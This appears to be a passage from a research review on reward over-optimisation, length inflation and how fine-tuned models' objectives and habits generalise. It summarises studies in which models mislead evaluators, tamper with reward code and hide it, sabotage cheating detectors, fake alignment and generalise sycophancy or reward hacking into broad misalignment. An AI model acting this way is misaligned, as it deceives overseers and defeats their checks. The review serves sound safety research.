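Answers can also keep getting longer throughout training. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and a reward model increased its answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens each. With a modified reward that discouraged unnecessary length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. In that run, answers grew longer before they became shorter, so the early growth may still have helped the model improve.

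### Frozen and updated rewards

A policy has more opportunity to exploit a reward that stays the same while the policy changes. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared a frozen reward with one that they updated during training. Their reward came from a classifier that distinguished responses written by GPT-5.1 from the policy's own. It used eight features, including length and AI ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table compares two runs that started from the same SFT version of Qwen2.5-3B:

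| Reward | Average tokens, first 50 steps | Average tokens, last 50 steps | Final win rate against the original Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 574 | 1,480 | 58.1% |
| Updated | 553 | 648 | 85.8% |

The GPT-5.1 responses averaged 532 tokens, so neither policy needed to write much more to match them. But the frozen classifier had positive weights on length and length squared, so the reward could keep rising for answers far longer than the examples. The SFT model's win rate was 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward made the model worse.

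When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the frozen and updated rewards gave almost the same win rates, 83.7% and 84.6%. Length therefore seems to explain most of the harm from freezing the reward. The effect depended on the starting model, since answers stayed much shorter when training began from the Instruct model. The reward came from example responses, not preferences. The win rates cover only the final policies, so they don't show whether the frozen run improved before it deteriorated.

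Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated what periodic retraining might do in ordinary RLHF. If a distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each, and the distances add, the gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. In the worked example, one round to $d = 8$ gives a gold score of 1.35, while two rounds of 4 give 3.56.

The simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) partly support this calculation. Over-optimisation tended to decrease as the reward models were retrained, but each round brought smaller gains. Restarting each round from the base policy was reliable, while policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

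Penalties that change during training may have a similar benefit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that in clinical counselling and creative writing, reward-model scores rose steadily but benchmark scores eventually fell. Evolving penalties delayed that fall and raised the peak benchmark score.

### Approval without correctness

Human approval can also rise without a matching gain in substance. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, and rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

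| Task and reward | Increase in human approval | Wrong answers approved before PPO | Wrong answers approved after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, it improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often.

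These results may not represent normal RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that they think made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

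Even if the original results were sound, they would be weak evidence about learning order, because the study compares models before and after PPO, with no checkpoints in between. Correctness could have stayed flat throughout, or it could have risen and then fallen back while approval kept growing.

### How length can produce the whole curve

Over-optimisation curves combine every feature into one score, so they are compatible with early gains in length. For instance, the early rise in win rate in Park and colleagues' DPO run could reflect better content, a judge's preference for longer answers, or useful detail in the added text.

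A single feature can both help and harm. Suppose the proxy rewards only length, and an answer $L$ standard deviations longer than the starting average has a true value of $aL - bL^2$. The first extra words add useful detail, but later ones waste the reader's time. If lengths start out normally distributed, optimisation moves their average from 0 to $\delta$ without changing their spread. The KL divergence is then $\delta^2/2$, so $\delta = \sqrt{2}\,d$, and the average true value changes by

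$$a\delta - b\delta^2 = d\,\big(\sqrt{2}\,a - 2b\,d\big)$$

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}\,a$ and $\beta = 2b$. If $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, quality peaks when answers are 1.5 standard deviations longer than at the start, and returns to its starting level when they are 3 standard deviations longer. Quality rises and then falls even though the policy has learned only to write more, so a curve of this shape can't show whether substance or a surface heuristic changed first.

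Researchers could separate the possible causes of the early rise by taking measurements at closely spaced checkpoints before the peak. They would need to check answers for correctness and completeness without a reward model, compare answers of equal length, and give versions without the added material to judges who can verify the content.

| Cause of the early rise | Correctness and completeness | Quality at equal length | Effect of removing the added text |
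|---|---|---|---|
| The judge prefers longer answers | No change | No change | Judge's score falls, but verified quality doesn't |
| Extra length is useful at first | Completeness improves | Little change | Verified quality falls before the peak and rises after it |
| Substance improves independently of length | Correctness improves | Improves | Little change in verified quality |

More than one cause may operate in the same run, so the size of each effect matters as well as its presence. Another check is to repeat the run with a reward that ignores length. If the early rise in measured quality disappears while KL divergence grows at a similar rate, length probably caused the rise.

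## Accounts of how a trained model's objectives form, and what each predicts

Even a study that found answer length rising before correctness would show only how a model's answers changed. A theory of how training produces objectives is also needed to draw conclusions about the model's objectives, meaning the outcomes its choices tend to bring about across many situations. On the heuristics-first account, objectives develop from narrow rules. On the concept-first account, a pretrained model already has a concept of what its trainers want, and fine-tuning makes that concept guide its behaviour. On the selection account, fine-tuning favours some of the characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining.

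### Heuristics first

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, uses a friend's smile as an example. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active when the friend is nearby.

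Pope and Turner describe how a shard forms in a baby who likes juice. The baby sips from a pouch, the sugar triggers a reward, and the reward strengthens a simple rule of reaching for a pouch when one is in view. Once she has a rough mental model of the room, she can also get juice by turning round to find a pouch behind her, so reward strengthens that too. Later she learns to plan, and the juice-shard favours plans she expects to end with juice. It favours juice rather than the reward itself because the thoughts that led to the sip were about a pouch. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people wouldn't want a wire that directly stimulated their brain's reward circuits.

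Supporters of the theory expect AI systems trained by reinforcement learning to develop similarly. Early in training, a system would acquire many rules, each tied to a feature that happened to accompany reward. If it later learned to plan, its actions would reflect a compromise among the larger shards when they conflicted. The shards might also lead it to resist being changed, much as people avoid heroin because they foresee that it would displace other things they care about. In preference fine-tuning, a policy might acquire separate rules for length, bullet points and agreement, each active in the contexts where it had earned reward.

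The low-hanging fruit prior, which researchers described in 2023, is training's tendency to improve a partial solution instead of replacing it with a simpler one that works only when complete. It arises because gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the loss on the current batch of data.

The researchers illustrate this by comparing two ways of solving a task. The first uses two circuits (parts of a network that each do a particular job). Each needs 10 correct parameters and is useful by itself. The second uses a single circuit that needs 15 correct parameters and is useless until all of them are right. The single circuit is simpler overall but harder to find. If every parameter had two settings and training guessed at random, finding it would take about 33,000 guesses on average, compared with about 2,000 for finding the two smaller circuits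 in turn. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, but it has the same difficulty finding solutions that offer no reward for partial progress.

In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, and either was enough to determine the label. The network learned both at similar rates. This fits the idea that networks combine several partial solutions, but it doesn't show that an easy feature delays a hard one, because the researchers made the two about equally difficult to learn. In a second experiment, on modular addition, circuits often formed in pairs or threes, which would be unlikely if training searched for them strictly one at a time.

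A more pessimistic variant of the heuristics-first account adds a later stage. Early in training, the network does not yet represent what its trainers are rewarding, so gradient descent builds rules on whatever correlates with it. By the time the network does represent it, the rules work so well that replacing them would bring little improvement. Later, the network may develop general-purpose search, the ability to find a plan for almost any goal. Search makes the old rules obsolete as methods because it can do what they did more accurately and flexibly.

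The rules still affect the outcome, because the easiest way for training to use the new ability is to direct it at whatever the rules already promoted. A rule such as "write more" would then become a goal, and the model would look for new ways to achieve it. In this variant, a sufficiently capable model eventually recognises that its goals differ from its trainers' and hides the difference.

Shard theory may also apply only up to some level of capability. *What should we think about shard theory* treats it as a useful description of current networks, but suggests that smarter ones may form an accurate concept of reward and pursue reward itself. Such a model might write long answers for one reward model and short ones for another, with no lasting preference for either length.

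### Concept first

David Wheaton is among those who argue that language models are unlikely to develop deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates during training so that it can pursue different goals later. Such a model would need goals that extend beyond the current training episode. It would also need to understand what its trainers want and know that it is in training. Wheaton argues that the order in which these properties develop is crucial, and that the dangerous case is a model that acquires a substitute goal before it understands the intended one.

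Wheaton thinks pretraining makes that order unlikely. A pretrained model already has concepts of following instructions and behaving ethically, while next-token prediction does little to encourage long-term goals. Fine-tuning then only has to make the existing concepts control behaviour. Whenever a substitute rule and the intended goal lead to different answers, pursuing the intended goal gets more reward, so gradient descent should favour it. Wheaton puts the probability of deceptive alignment in transformative AI below 1% by default.

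The model's concept can be inaccurate at first. Suppose a model's goal is to follow its trainers' ethical rules, but it has learned one of them incorrectly. It has no separate goal to protect, so when the error lowers its reward, training should correct it. But a model whose goal is to make paperclips can learn exactly what its trainers want and still keep that goal.

Wheaton limits the argument to areas with plenty of pretraining data, so it may not cover robotics. He also excludes models that learn to exploit biases in the feedback. This second exclusion matters a great deal for surface heuristics, because if annotators prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one, the update favours the long answer however well the model understands correctness. A policy that writes too much because its reward model scores length too highly therefore doesn't contradict his argument, but it shows that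 understanding the intended goal isn't enough when the feedback rewards something else.

### Selection among learned characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the selection account in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict stories, speeches and forum arguments, a language model has to learn how people of many kinds behave. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, which answers users.

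The formal version of the account in *The persona selection model* resembles Bayesian updating. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Each training example raises the weight of the Assistants that would have given that response and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, so different conversations can bring out different versions of the Assistant.

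Suppose there are two possible Assistants, a talkative teacher with a weight of 10% and a terse expert with a weight of 90%. The teacher writes a long answer 60% of the time and agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, compared with 20% and 10% for the expert. Each training example with a long answer triples the odds in favour of the teacher, so four such examples raise the teacher's weight to 90%. The share of long answers rises from 24% to 56%, and agreement with mistakes from 12% to 28%, although none of the examples contained a mistake.

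The penalised objective used in preference fine-tuning gives a similar result. If the reference model's responses come from a mixture of characters $c$, the ideal policy for a prompt $x$ gives each character the weight

$$P^*(c\mid x) \;\propto\; P(c\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

In the selection account, training gives more weight to characters whose responses earn high rewards. The formula for this change applies to each prompt separately, so a lookup table with separate character weights for each prompt could satisfy it. The account also requires the network to share character weights across prompts, so that training on history questions changes which character answers medical questions.

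Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, provide evidence that the necessary traits exist early. They had 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B continue stories about a character with a trait, such as sycophancy, and about a character with the opposite trait. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction for the trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding these early directions to the finished Instruct model's activations still made it express the traits.

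Adding the directions for sycophancy and evil had less effect after DPO than after SFT, which suggests that preference tuning suppressed traits it had not created. Moskvoretskii and colleagues interpret the results as support for the selection account. The results are also consistent with the other accounts, because the concept-first account also requires useful concepts to exist before fine-tuning, and a narrow rule could use a direction that already existed.

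Other findings fit the selection account less well. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on stories about people picked up arbitrary quirks from the characters, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Pretraining is unlikely to have supplied a coherent character with that habit. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. They consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only reweights what the model already had, and they leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain.

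They also describe a hybrid case, in which a model trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character is holding the user's attention, even though none of the characters aims to keep users engaged. A crude rule would then choose among sophisticated characters, so the heuristics-first and selection accounts would both be partly right.

### What each account predicts

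The accounts are mainly about motivations, not answer length or formatting, so several of the predictions below are inferences from them.

| Account | Order of change | Early habits | New contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory and the low-hanging fruit prior | Cheap features that earn reward change first, and more complex behaviour builds on them | Mostly persist, though later training can weaken or overwrite them | Habits appear where the situation resembles the one that earned reward |
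| Heuristics with later general-purpose search | Cheap features first, then flexible planning | Become obsolete as methods but survive as goals | The model finds new ways to achieve what the old rules promoted |
| Concept first | Behaviour moves early towards the intended goal in many contexts | Fade wherever accurate feedback counts against them | Behaviour follows the model's understanding of what its trainers want |
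| Selection among characters | Traits that belong to the same character change together | Persist while the favoured character has them | Traits spread to unrelated tasks, but context can bring out another character |

The accounts disagree most clearly about features that training doesn't reward. If training rewards only length, the heuristics-first account predicts longer answers and little else. The selection account predicts that other habits of long-winded characters will also appear, perhaps including a warmer tone or more agreement. Finding these habits would not be enough to decide between the accounts, because a reward model might have rewarded them too. A researcher would have to use a reward that depends only on length, as Singhal and colleagues did, and compare traits that aren't directly connected with length.

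The accounts also differ on how long a heuristic should last once the reward stops favouring it. Suppose that, halfway through a run, developers replace a reward biased towards long answers with an accurate one that neither rewards nor penalises length directly. Under the concept-first account, padding should disappear where it makes answers less useful. Under the heuristics-first account, it should last longer, especially where it does little harm. Under the selection account, the result depends on whether the character that now earns the most reward is talkative.

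Some evidence suggests that preferences can spread beyond the contexts of training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. On heads, the user would pose a probability puzzle, a task the model preferred, and on tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. Continuing the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The tendency held across variants of the test, while the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had focused on the assistant's replies, not the user's messages, so a rule confined to those replies can't explain the result. Marks and colleagues note that several views of the model can explain it, including one in which the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences.

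Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could change these predictions. A comment on *The persona selection model* cites AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, which predicts that scaled-up training will distort the existing persona instead of switching to another. Marks and colleagues also expect heavier post-training to leave more room for objectives that don't come from any persona. But they report that the persona selection model did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

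### From early changes to objectives

A policy that starts to write longer answers may be following a rule to write more, trying to be thorough, trying to earn a high score or imitating a talkative teacher. These can all produce the same text on ordinary training prompts. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* explains that training may not distinguish them because it selects whatever internal patterns lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that motivations that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes after deployment.

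More samples from the same kind of prompt won't distinguish between motivations that produce the same behaviour. *From personas to intentions* argues for also examining a model's internals and intervening to make competing motivations produce different behaviour. To test why a model writes long answers, for example, a researcher could ask for a one-word answer or tell the model that the grader penalises long ones. A model that had learned a rule to write more would still give longer answers in both cases, unless the rule had become tied to particular contexts. A model seeking a high score would shorten its answer when told about the penalty.

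Shard theorists can reply that this demands too much. They define a value as any influence on decisions that certain contexts activate, so a tendency to choose longer answers is already a small value, even without a hidden objective behind it. This position is consistent, but it makes the early habit much weaker evidence, because observing the habit then shows only that the model has it. Whether a broader objective grows out of the habit is a separate question. Testing that requires following the habit until the model can plan, then checking whether its plans serve the same end.

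Early gains in length are also poor evidence for choosing between the accounts, since all of them can explain the gains. On the heuristics-first account, length rises early because writing more is easy. On the concept-first account, the model may understand helpfulness to include thoroughness, or the feedback may favour length. On the selection account, fine-tuning may have favoured a talkative character. Length can rise first even in a lookup table, if the starting answers vary in length but are rarely correct. If two accounts seem equally likely, and early length gains have a probability of 90% under one and 70% under the other, observing the gains raises the first account's probability only from 50% to 56%.

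The heuristics-first account predicts not only early length gains but also, more specifically, that once a simple rule gets most of the available reward, the model will be slower to learn anything better. Park and colleagues' length-corrected DPO run is consistent with this prediction, though its policy also stayed closer to its starting point. A stronger test would compare training with and without the simple rule available, at equal KL divergence, and measure correctness directly.

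The accounts differ most over the effect of pretraining. Shard theory assumes a mostly randomly initialised cortex, and its examples begin with a baby who has almost no model of the world. The variant with general-purpose search requires rules to form before the network can represent what its trainers want. Neither describes a language model at the start of preference fine-tuning, because the model has already been trained on many human-written explanations of what makes an answer correct. If pretraining also taught the model to search for plans, then it could search before preference fine-tuning added any rules, and the variant's sequence could apply only to rules learned in pretraining.

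Supporters of the heuristics-first account reply that a model can have a concept without acting on it, just as geneticists understand genes without devoting their lives to spreading their own. They add that pretraining gives the model many habits, including wordiness and deference, that reward can strengthen immediately. They also argue that when feedback is imperfect, the change that raises reward fastest may be one that exploits the flaw, such as giving answers that look correct to a hurried annotator.

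These replies show that rules could still form early in a pretrained model. They don't restore the original reason for expecting rules to come first, which was that the network had nothing better to use. The argument now depends on whether reward reinforces an existing habit before an existing concept. Which comes first can vary with the judge, the model and the question, so the order in one run is weak evidence about how objectives form in general.

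## Experiments on whether trained habits stay narrow or generalise

Researchers can test the accounts of how objectives form by training a model on a habit in some situations and checking whether it appears in others. If the model has learned separate rules, training on some of them should leave the rest unchanged. If it has learned something broader, its behaviour should also change in situations that weren't part of the training.

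If a model trained to agree with users about politics also agrees with them about chemistry, it has learned a wider rule than the data required. If it also starts to deceive people, the agreement and the deception probably share a cause, which might be an objective, a character or the loss of earlier safety training. A model can follow a wide rule, such as writing everything in capitals, without having an objective. Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that look like bad behaviour, so a good experiment includes a control model trained on the same prompts with good responses.

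### Habits tied to incidental features of a prompt

The best evidence for narrow habits comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and a model can associate each behaviour with an accidental feature of the dataset meant to teach it.

The researchers built a search tool to find such habits. A language model writes hundreds of prompts from short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian", and a judge scores how inappropriate the target model's responses are. The next round favours descriptions that led to high scores. A second tool looks for the source of a failure in the training data. It finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that best match the faulty behaviour and counts the features that their prompts share.

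Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in very formal language. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

About 250 training examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also rejected true claims phrased the same way, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training new models. When they removed those examples, or added true claims with correct answers, the models made fewer mistaken denials and still rejected over 90% of false claims. Putting other exchanges before the question also reduced the denials, even when those exchanges were themselves denials, so the habit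 evidently depended on a short question appearing alone.

However, the 250 examples belonged to a set of about 11,000 that taught the model to push back against users. Leaving out that larger set made mistaken denials less common in general, so a narrow habit can draw on a broader tendency.

Murray and colleagues then followed three habits through Tülu 3's training stages: giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, omitting the introduction when asked to "Write a Python function", and using a particular solution format for elaborately framed mathematics problems. They measured how much more often each habit appeared when the prompt contained its trigger. DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage strengthened some habits and weakened others but generally did not remove them, and the researchers found no simple way to predict the changes.

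One of Tülu 3's habits persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematical answers, even though the habit led to wrong ones. In one of the model's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other mathematics data. The responses in that dataset often called a Python algebra library, which Tülu 3 cannot run, so it made up the output. Adding LaTeX to test problems without changing their meaning raised the model's use of the library by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The habit's persistence fits poorly with the concept-first account, which predicts that a habit will fade where accurate feedback counts against it, although the training problems may seldom have triggered this one.

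These results fit the heuristics-first account, in which rules become active in particular contexts. They also resemble the finding that models trained from the same base model give in to users on different questions depending on their later training. But the search tool looks for failures, so it can't show what share of a model's behaviour works this way. The models also learned these habits from supervised examples, not from reward.

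### Style habits that spread from mathematics

Other style habits generalise well beyond their training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with correct solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation.

The researchers could stop either habit from spreading by adding an instruction to the training prompts. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals instead stopped the capitals but not the Spanish. The instruction to speak Spanish makes the Spanish responses unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The researchers found the same selective effect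 in Qwen2.5-7B.

The two habits, Spanish and capitals, spread to new subjects but remained separable from each other, which is consistent with the model having learned a broad rule for each. The selection account predicts that traits change together when they belong to the same character. Spanish and capitals suggest no particular character, so this result is a weak test of that account. The training data also contained no ordinary answers in English, so nothing in it indicated that the style was only for mathematics.

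Trained habits can spread in a similar way in reinforcement learning. *RLAR* (2026) reports that three policies trained with learned reward models scored zero on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark because they used the answer format of another benchmark for both, despite explicit instructions. Since the zero scores reflect the format, they do not show whether the policies had become worse at mathematics.

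### From sycophancy to other behaviour

Sycophancy offers a more demanding test because agreement with users is a common surface heuristic and researchers have looked for its effects on quite different behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on about 10,000 sycophantic responses. They then removed every test question on a subject that appeared in the training data and measured the change in each remaining behaviour as

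$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\mathrm{after}} - r_{\mathrm{before}}}{1 - r_{\mathrm{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the rate of bad responses. A rise from 10% to 40% gives 0.33, meaning that a third of the possible increase occurred.

Across the eight models, the average change in the five behaviours other than sycophancy (deception, dangerous content, abusive content, discrimination and hostility to human control) was 0.33. Deception is the closest of these to sycophancy, but it can't account for the whole result, because even if it had risen by the maximum of 1, the other four would still have to average about 0.16. Control models trained on good responses to matching prompts showed almost no change across the study as a whole.

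Sycophancy also rose on questions outside the trained subjects, by between 0.22 and 0.83 in six models and by 0.05 or less in the other two. This test was narrow, because it had only 71 questions and 52 of them were about mathematics. In 50 of those 52, the user simply questioned an answer that the model had given.

If the models had learned only separate rules for agreeing with users, we would not expect the wider changes. Applying these results to preference fine-tuning still requires some caution, because Domingues and colleagues deliberately chose the most blatant version of each dataset, used supervised fine-tuning, trained each model once and relied on AI judges. A model that learns to agree slightly more often, from data in which most preferred responses are honest, may not change in the same way.

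*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward dishonestly. Early tasks rewarded agreement with users' political views, and later ones let the model alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then tested the model on a task it had not trained on, which gave it access to the code that calculated its reward.

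The model tampered with that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%), and in seven of those it also tried to hide what it had done. A model without the special training never tampered in 100,000 trials. At a rate of 0.14%, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is not due to chance. Training the model to stop gaming the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

This is evidence that dishonest habits can spread to a more serious form of dishonesty that training never rewarded. Because the series included several intermediate steps, it does not show that sycophancy alone produces this effect. The low rate is also evidence against the model having a settled objective of maximising reward, since a model that consistently pursued reward and recognised the opportunity would take it far more often than once in 700 attempts.

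### Reward-model biases that training left out

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether many surface heuristics can turn into one objective. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of those biases, and it also exploited the ones they had held out.

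Separate rules can't explain that result, because a rule for adding chocolate to recipes gives the model no reason to adopt an unrelated habit in another kind of answer. The model believed that reward models favoured all of these behaviours, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it thought would score well.

The documents also keep the result from transferring directly to ordinary RLHF. They listed the habits that reward models favour, including the held-out ones, and gave a single idea that connected them. In ordinary RLHF, a policy receives scores for its own responses but no list of the reward model's mistakes, so it could not discover a bias that training had neither rewarded nor described. The experiment therefore shows that a model can connect habits into an objective when it already has the connecting idea, but not that preference fine-tuning supplies that idea.

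Modern models may already have some of this knowledge, because pretraining data now include many papers on the tendency of reward models to favour long, formatted or agreeable answers. A more realistic version of the experiment would add no documents, reward a policy only for length and agreement, and check whether it also began to use more lists.

### When the general solution is easier to learn

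Work on emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, suggests that a broad rule can be easier to learn than a narrow one.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined models trained on harmful advice in one field, such as medicine. A model could fit this data by giving bad advice only in that field or by becoming harmful in general. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. The researchers had to add a KL penalty, which discouraged changes in the model's answers on other subjects, to get the narrow one.

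The general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one for a change of the same size, and it withstood random disturbances better. It also had more influence on the kind of text used in pretraining. So standard training tends to favour the general solution, even though the narrow one exists.

The general rule may be easier to learn because the model only has to learn to give bad advice, whereas the narrow rule also requires it to confine that advice to medicine. If pretraining has already given the model a direction for harmful behaviour, strengthening it may be the smallest useful change. The low-hanging fruit prior could then favour a broad disposition over a narrow rule, even though people usually cite it in support of the heuristics-first account.

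Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether varying the learning-rate schedule could keep a trained habit narrow. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and looked for a run that learned the advice as well as another run did but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences shrank as they tested the models on more questions, and they found no run that behaved meaningfully better. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The results show no clear early phase in which the model had learned only the financial habit, although training loss measures that habit only indirectly.

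The spread was uneven but partly predictable. The model's internal representation of a test question before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its answers would be afterwards. Questions and training prompts that the model represented similarly at the end of the prompt also tended to shift in similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues on related grounds that researchers should study the effect as generalisation from data, using similarity between representations, instead of describing models in human terms. Similarity could explain why a habit spreads to some questions and not others without assuming that the model has a character or objective.

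Reinforcement learning can produce the same broad change. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers in one of four fields: code, health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models became misaligned more generally, and some models' reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

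Their work on GPT-4o supports that suggestion. They found an internal feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. The selection account easily explains such a rapid reversal, since a few examples could restore the original character's weight. If each bad behaviour were a separate rule, training on unrelated examples should not remove them all.

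All these experiments began with strikingly bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice, which suggests a malicious or reckless character. A habit like adding a fourth bullet point suggests very little about character. The general solution may be easier to learn only when pretraining has already grouped the trained habit with many others.

### Generalisation from reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues used synthetic documents or prompts to give a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in production.

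The model learned to cheat and also developed two behaviours that training did not reward. In 12% of attempts at a related programming task, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. In about half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning showed that it was pretending to be aligned.

How the researchers framed cheating strongly affected the outcome. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated over 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Tan and colleagues used the same technique to separate Spanish from capitals. The rewarded actions were nearly the same with and without permission, so the actions alone don't determine how far a habit spreads. A theory based only on which actions reward strengthened would struggle to explain this difference. The selection account can explain it on the grounds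 that cheating with permission does not indicate a dishonest character.

An attempt to correct the misalignment with RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The correction was thus limited to some contexts, even though the misalignment had generalised broadly from a different kind of training.

Wang and colleagues report that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not produce broad misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models which had learned to cheat on its test problems also cheated on two other coding benchmarks, though less often on the harder one. A moderately general rule could explain why the habit carried over to similar tasks.

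*Countdown-Code* also provides some evidence on when cheating begins. In two models, it began when the true reward levelled off, and in two others when the true reward dropped, so real improvement did not depend on the models learning the shortcut first. The curves don't show whether the models cheated because they had stopped improving or stopped improving because cheating had become more rewarding.

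### Length, formatting and hedging

There is less evidence on the surface heuristics that preference fine-tuning most often strengthens. Murray and colleagues found length habits tied to context. When they gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its performance fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B barely changed. But Tülu 3 had learned this habit from supervised examples with short answers, not from a reward for length.

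Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested whether changing the length of a model's answers affects its expressed confidence. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a learned reward model, and in some runs subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also raised the model's expressed confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level.

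Length and confidence were therefore not independent in this model. This doesn't imply a shared objective, because dropping hedges also reduces the length penalty. At the stronger setting, leaving out an eight-token hedge raises the total reward by 0.64 points. The learned reward may also have been higher for confident wording.

A limited search found no experiment that used preference training to teach a habit of length, formatting or hedging in some contexts, then tested for both that habit and unrelated ones in other contexts. Such an experiment could reward long answers to history questions only, then measure length on mathematics questions and agreement and flattery on both subjects. A second run could reward long answers to history questions and short answers to mathematics questions. If length spread in the first run but not the second, the model would have learned a broad rule only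 because nothing in its training limited it.
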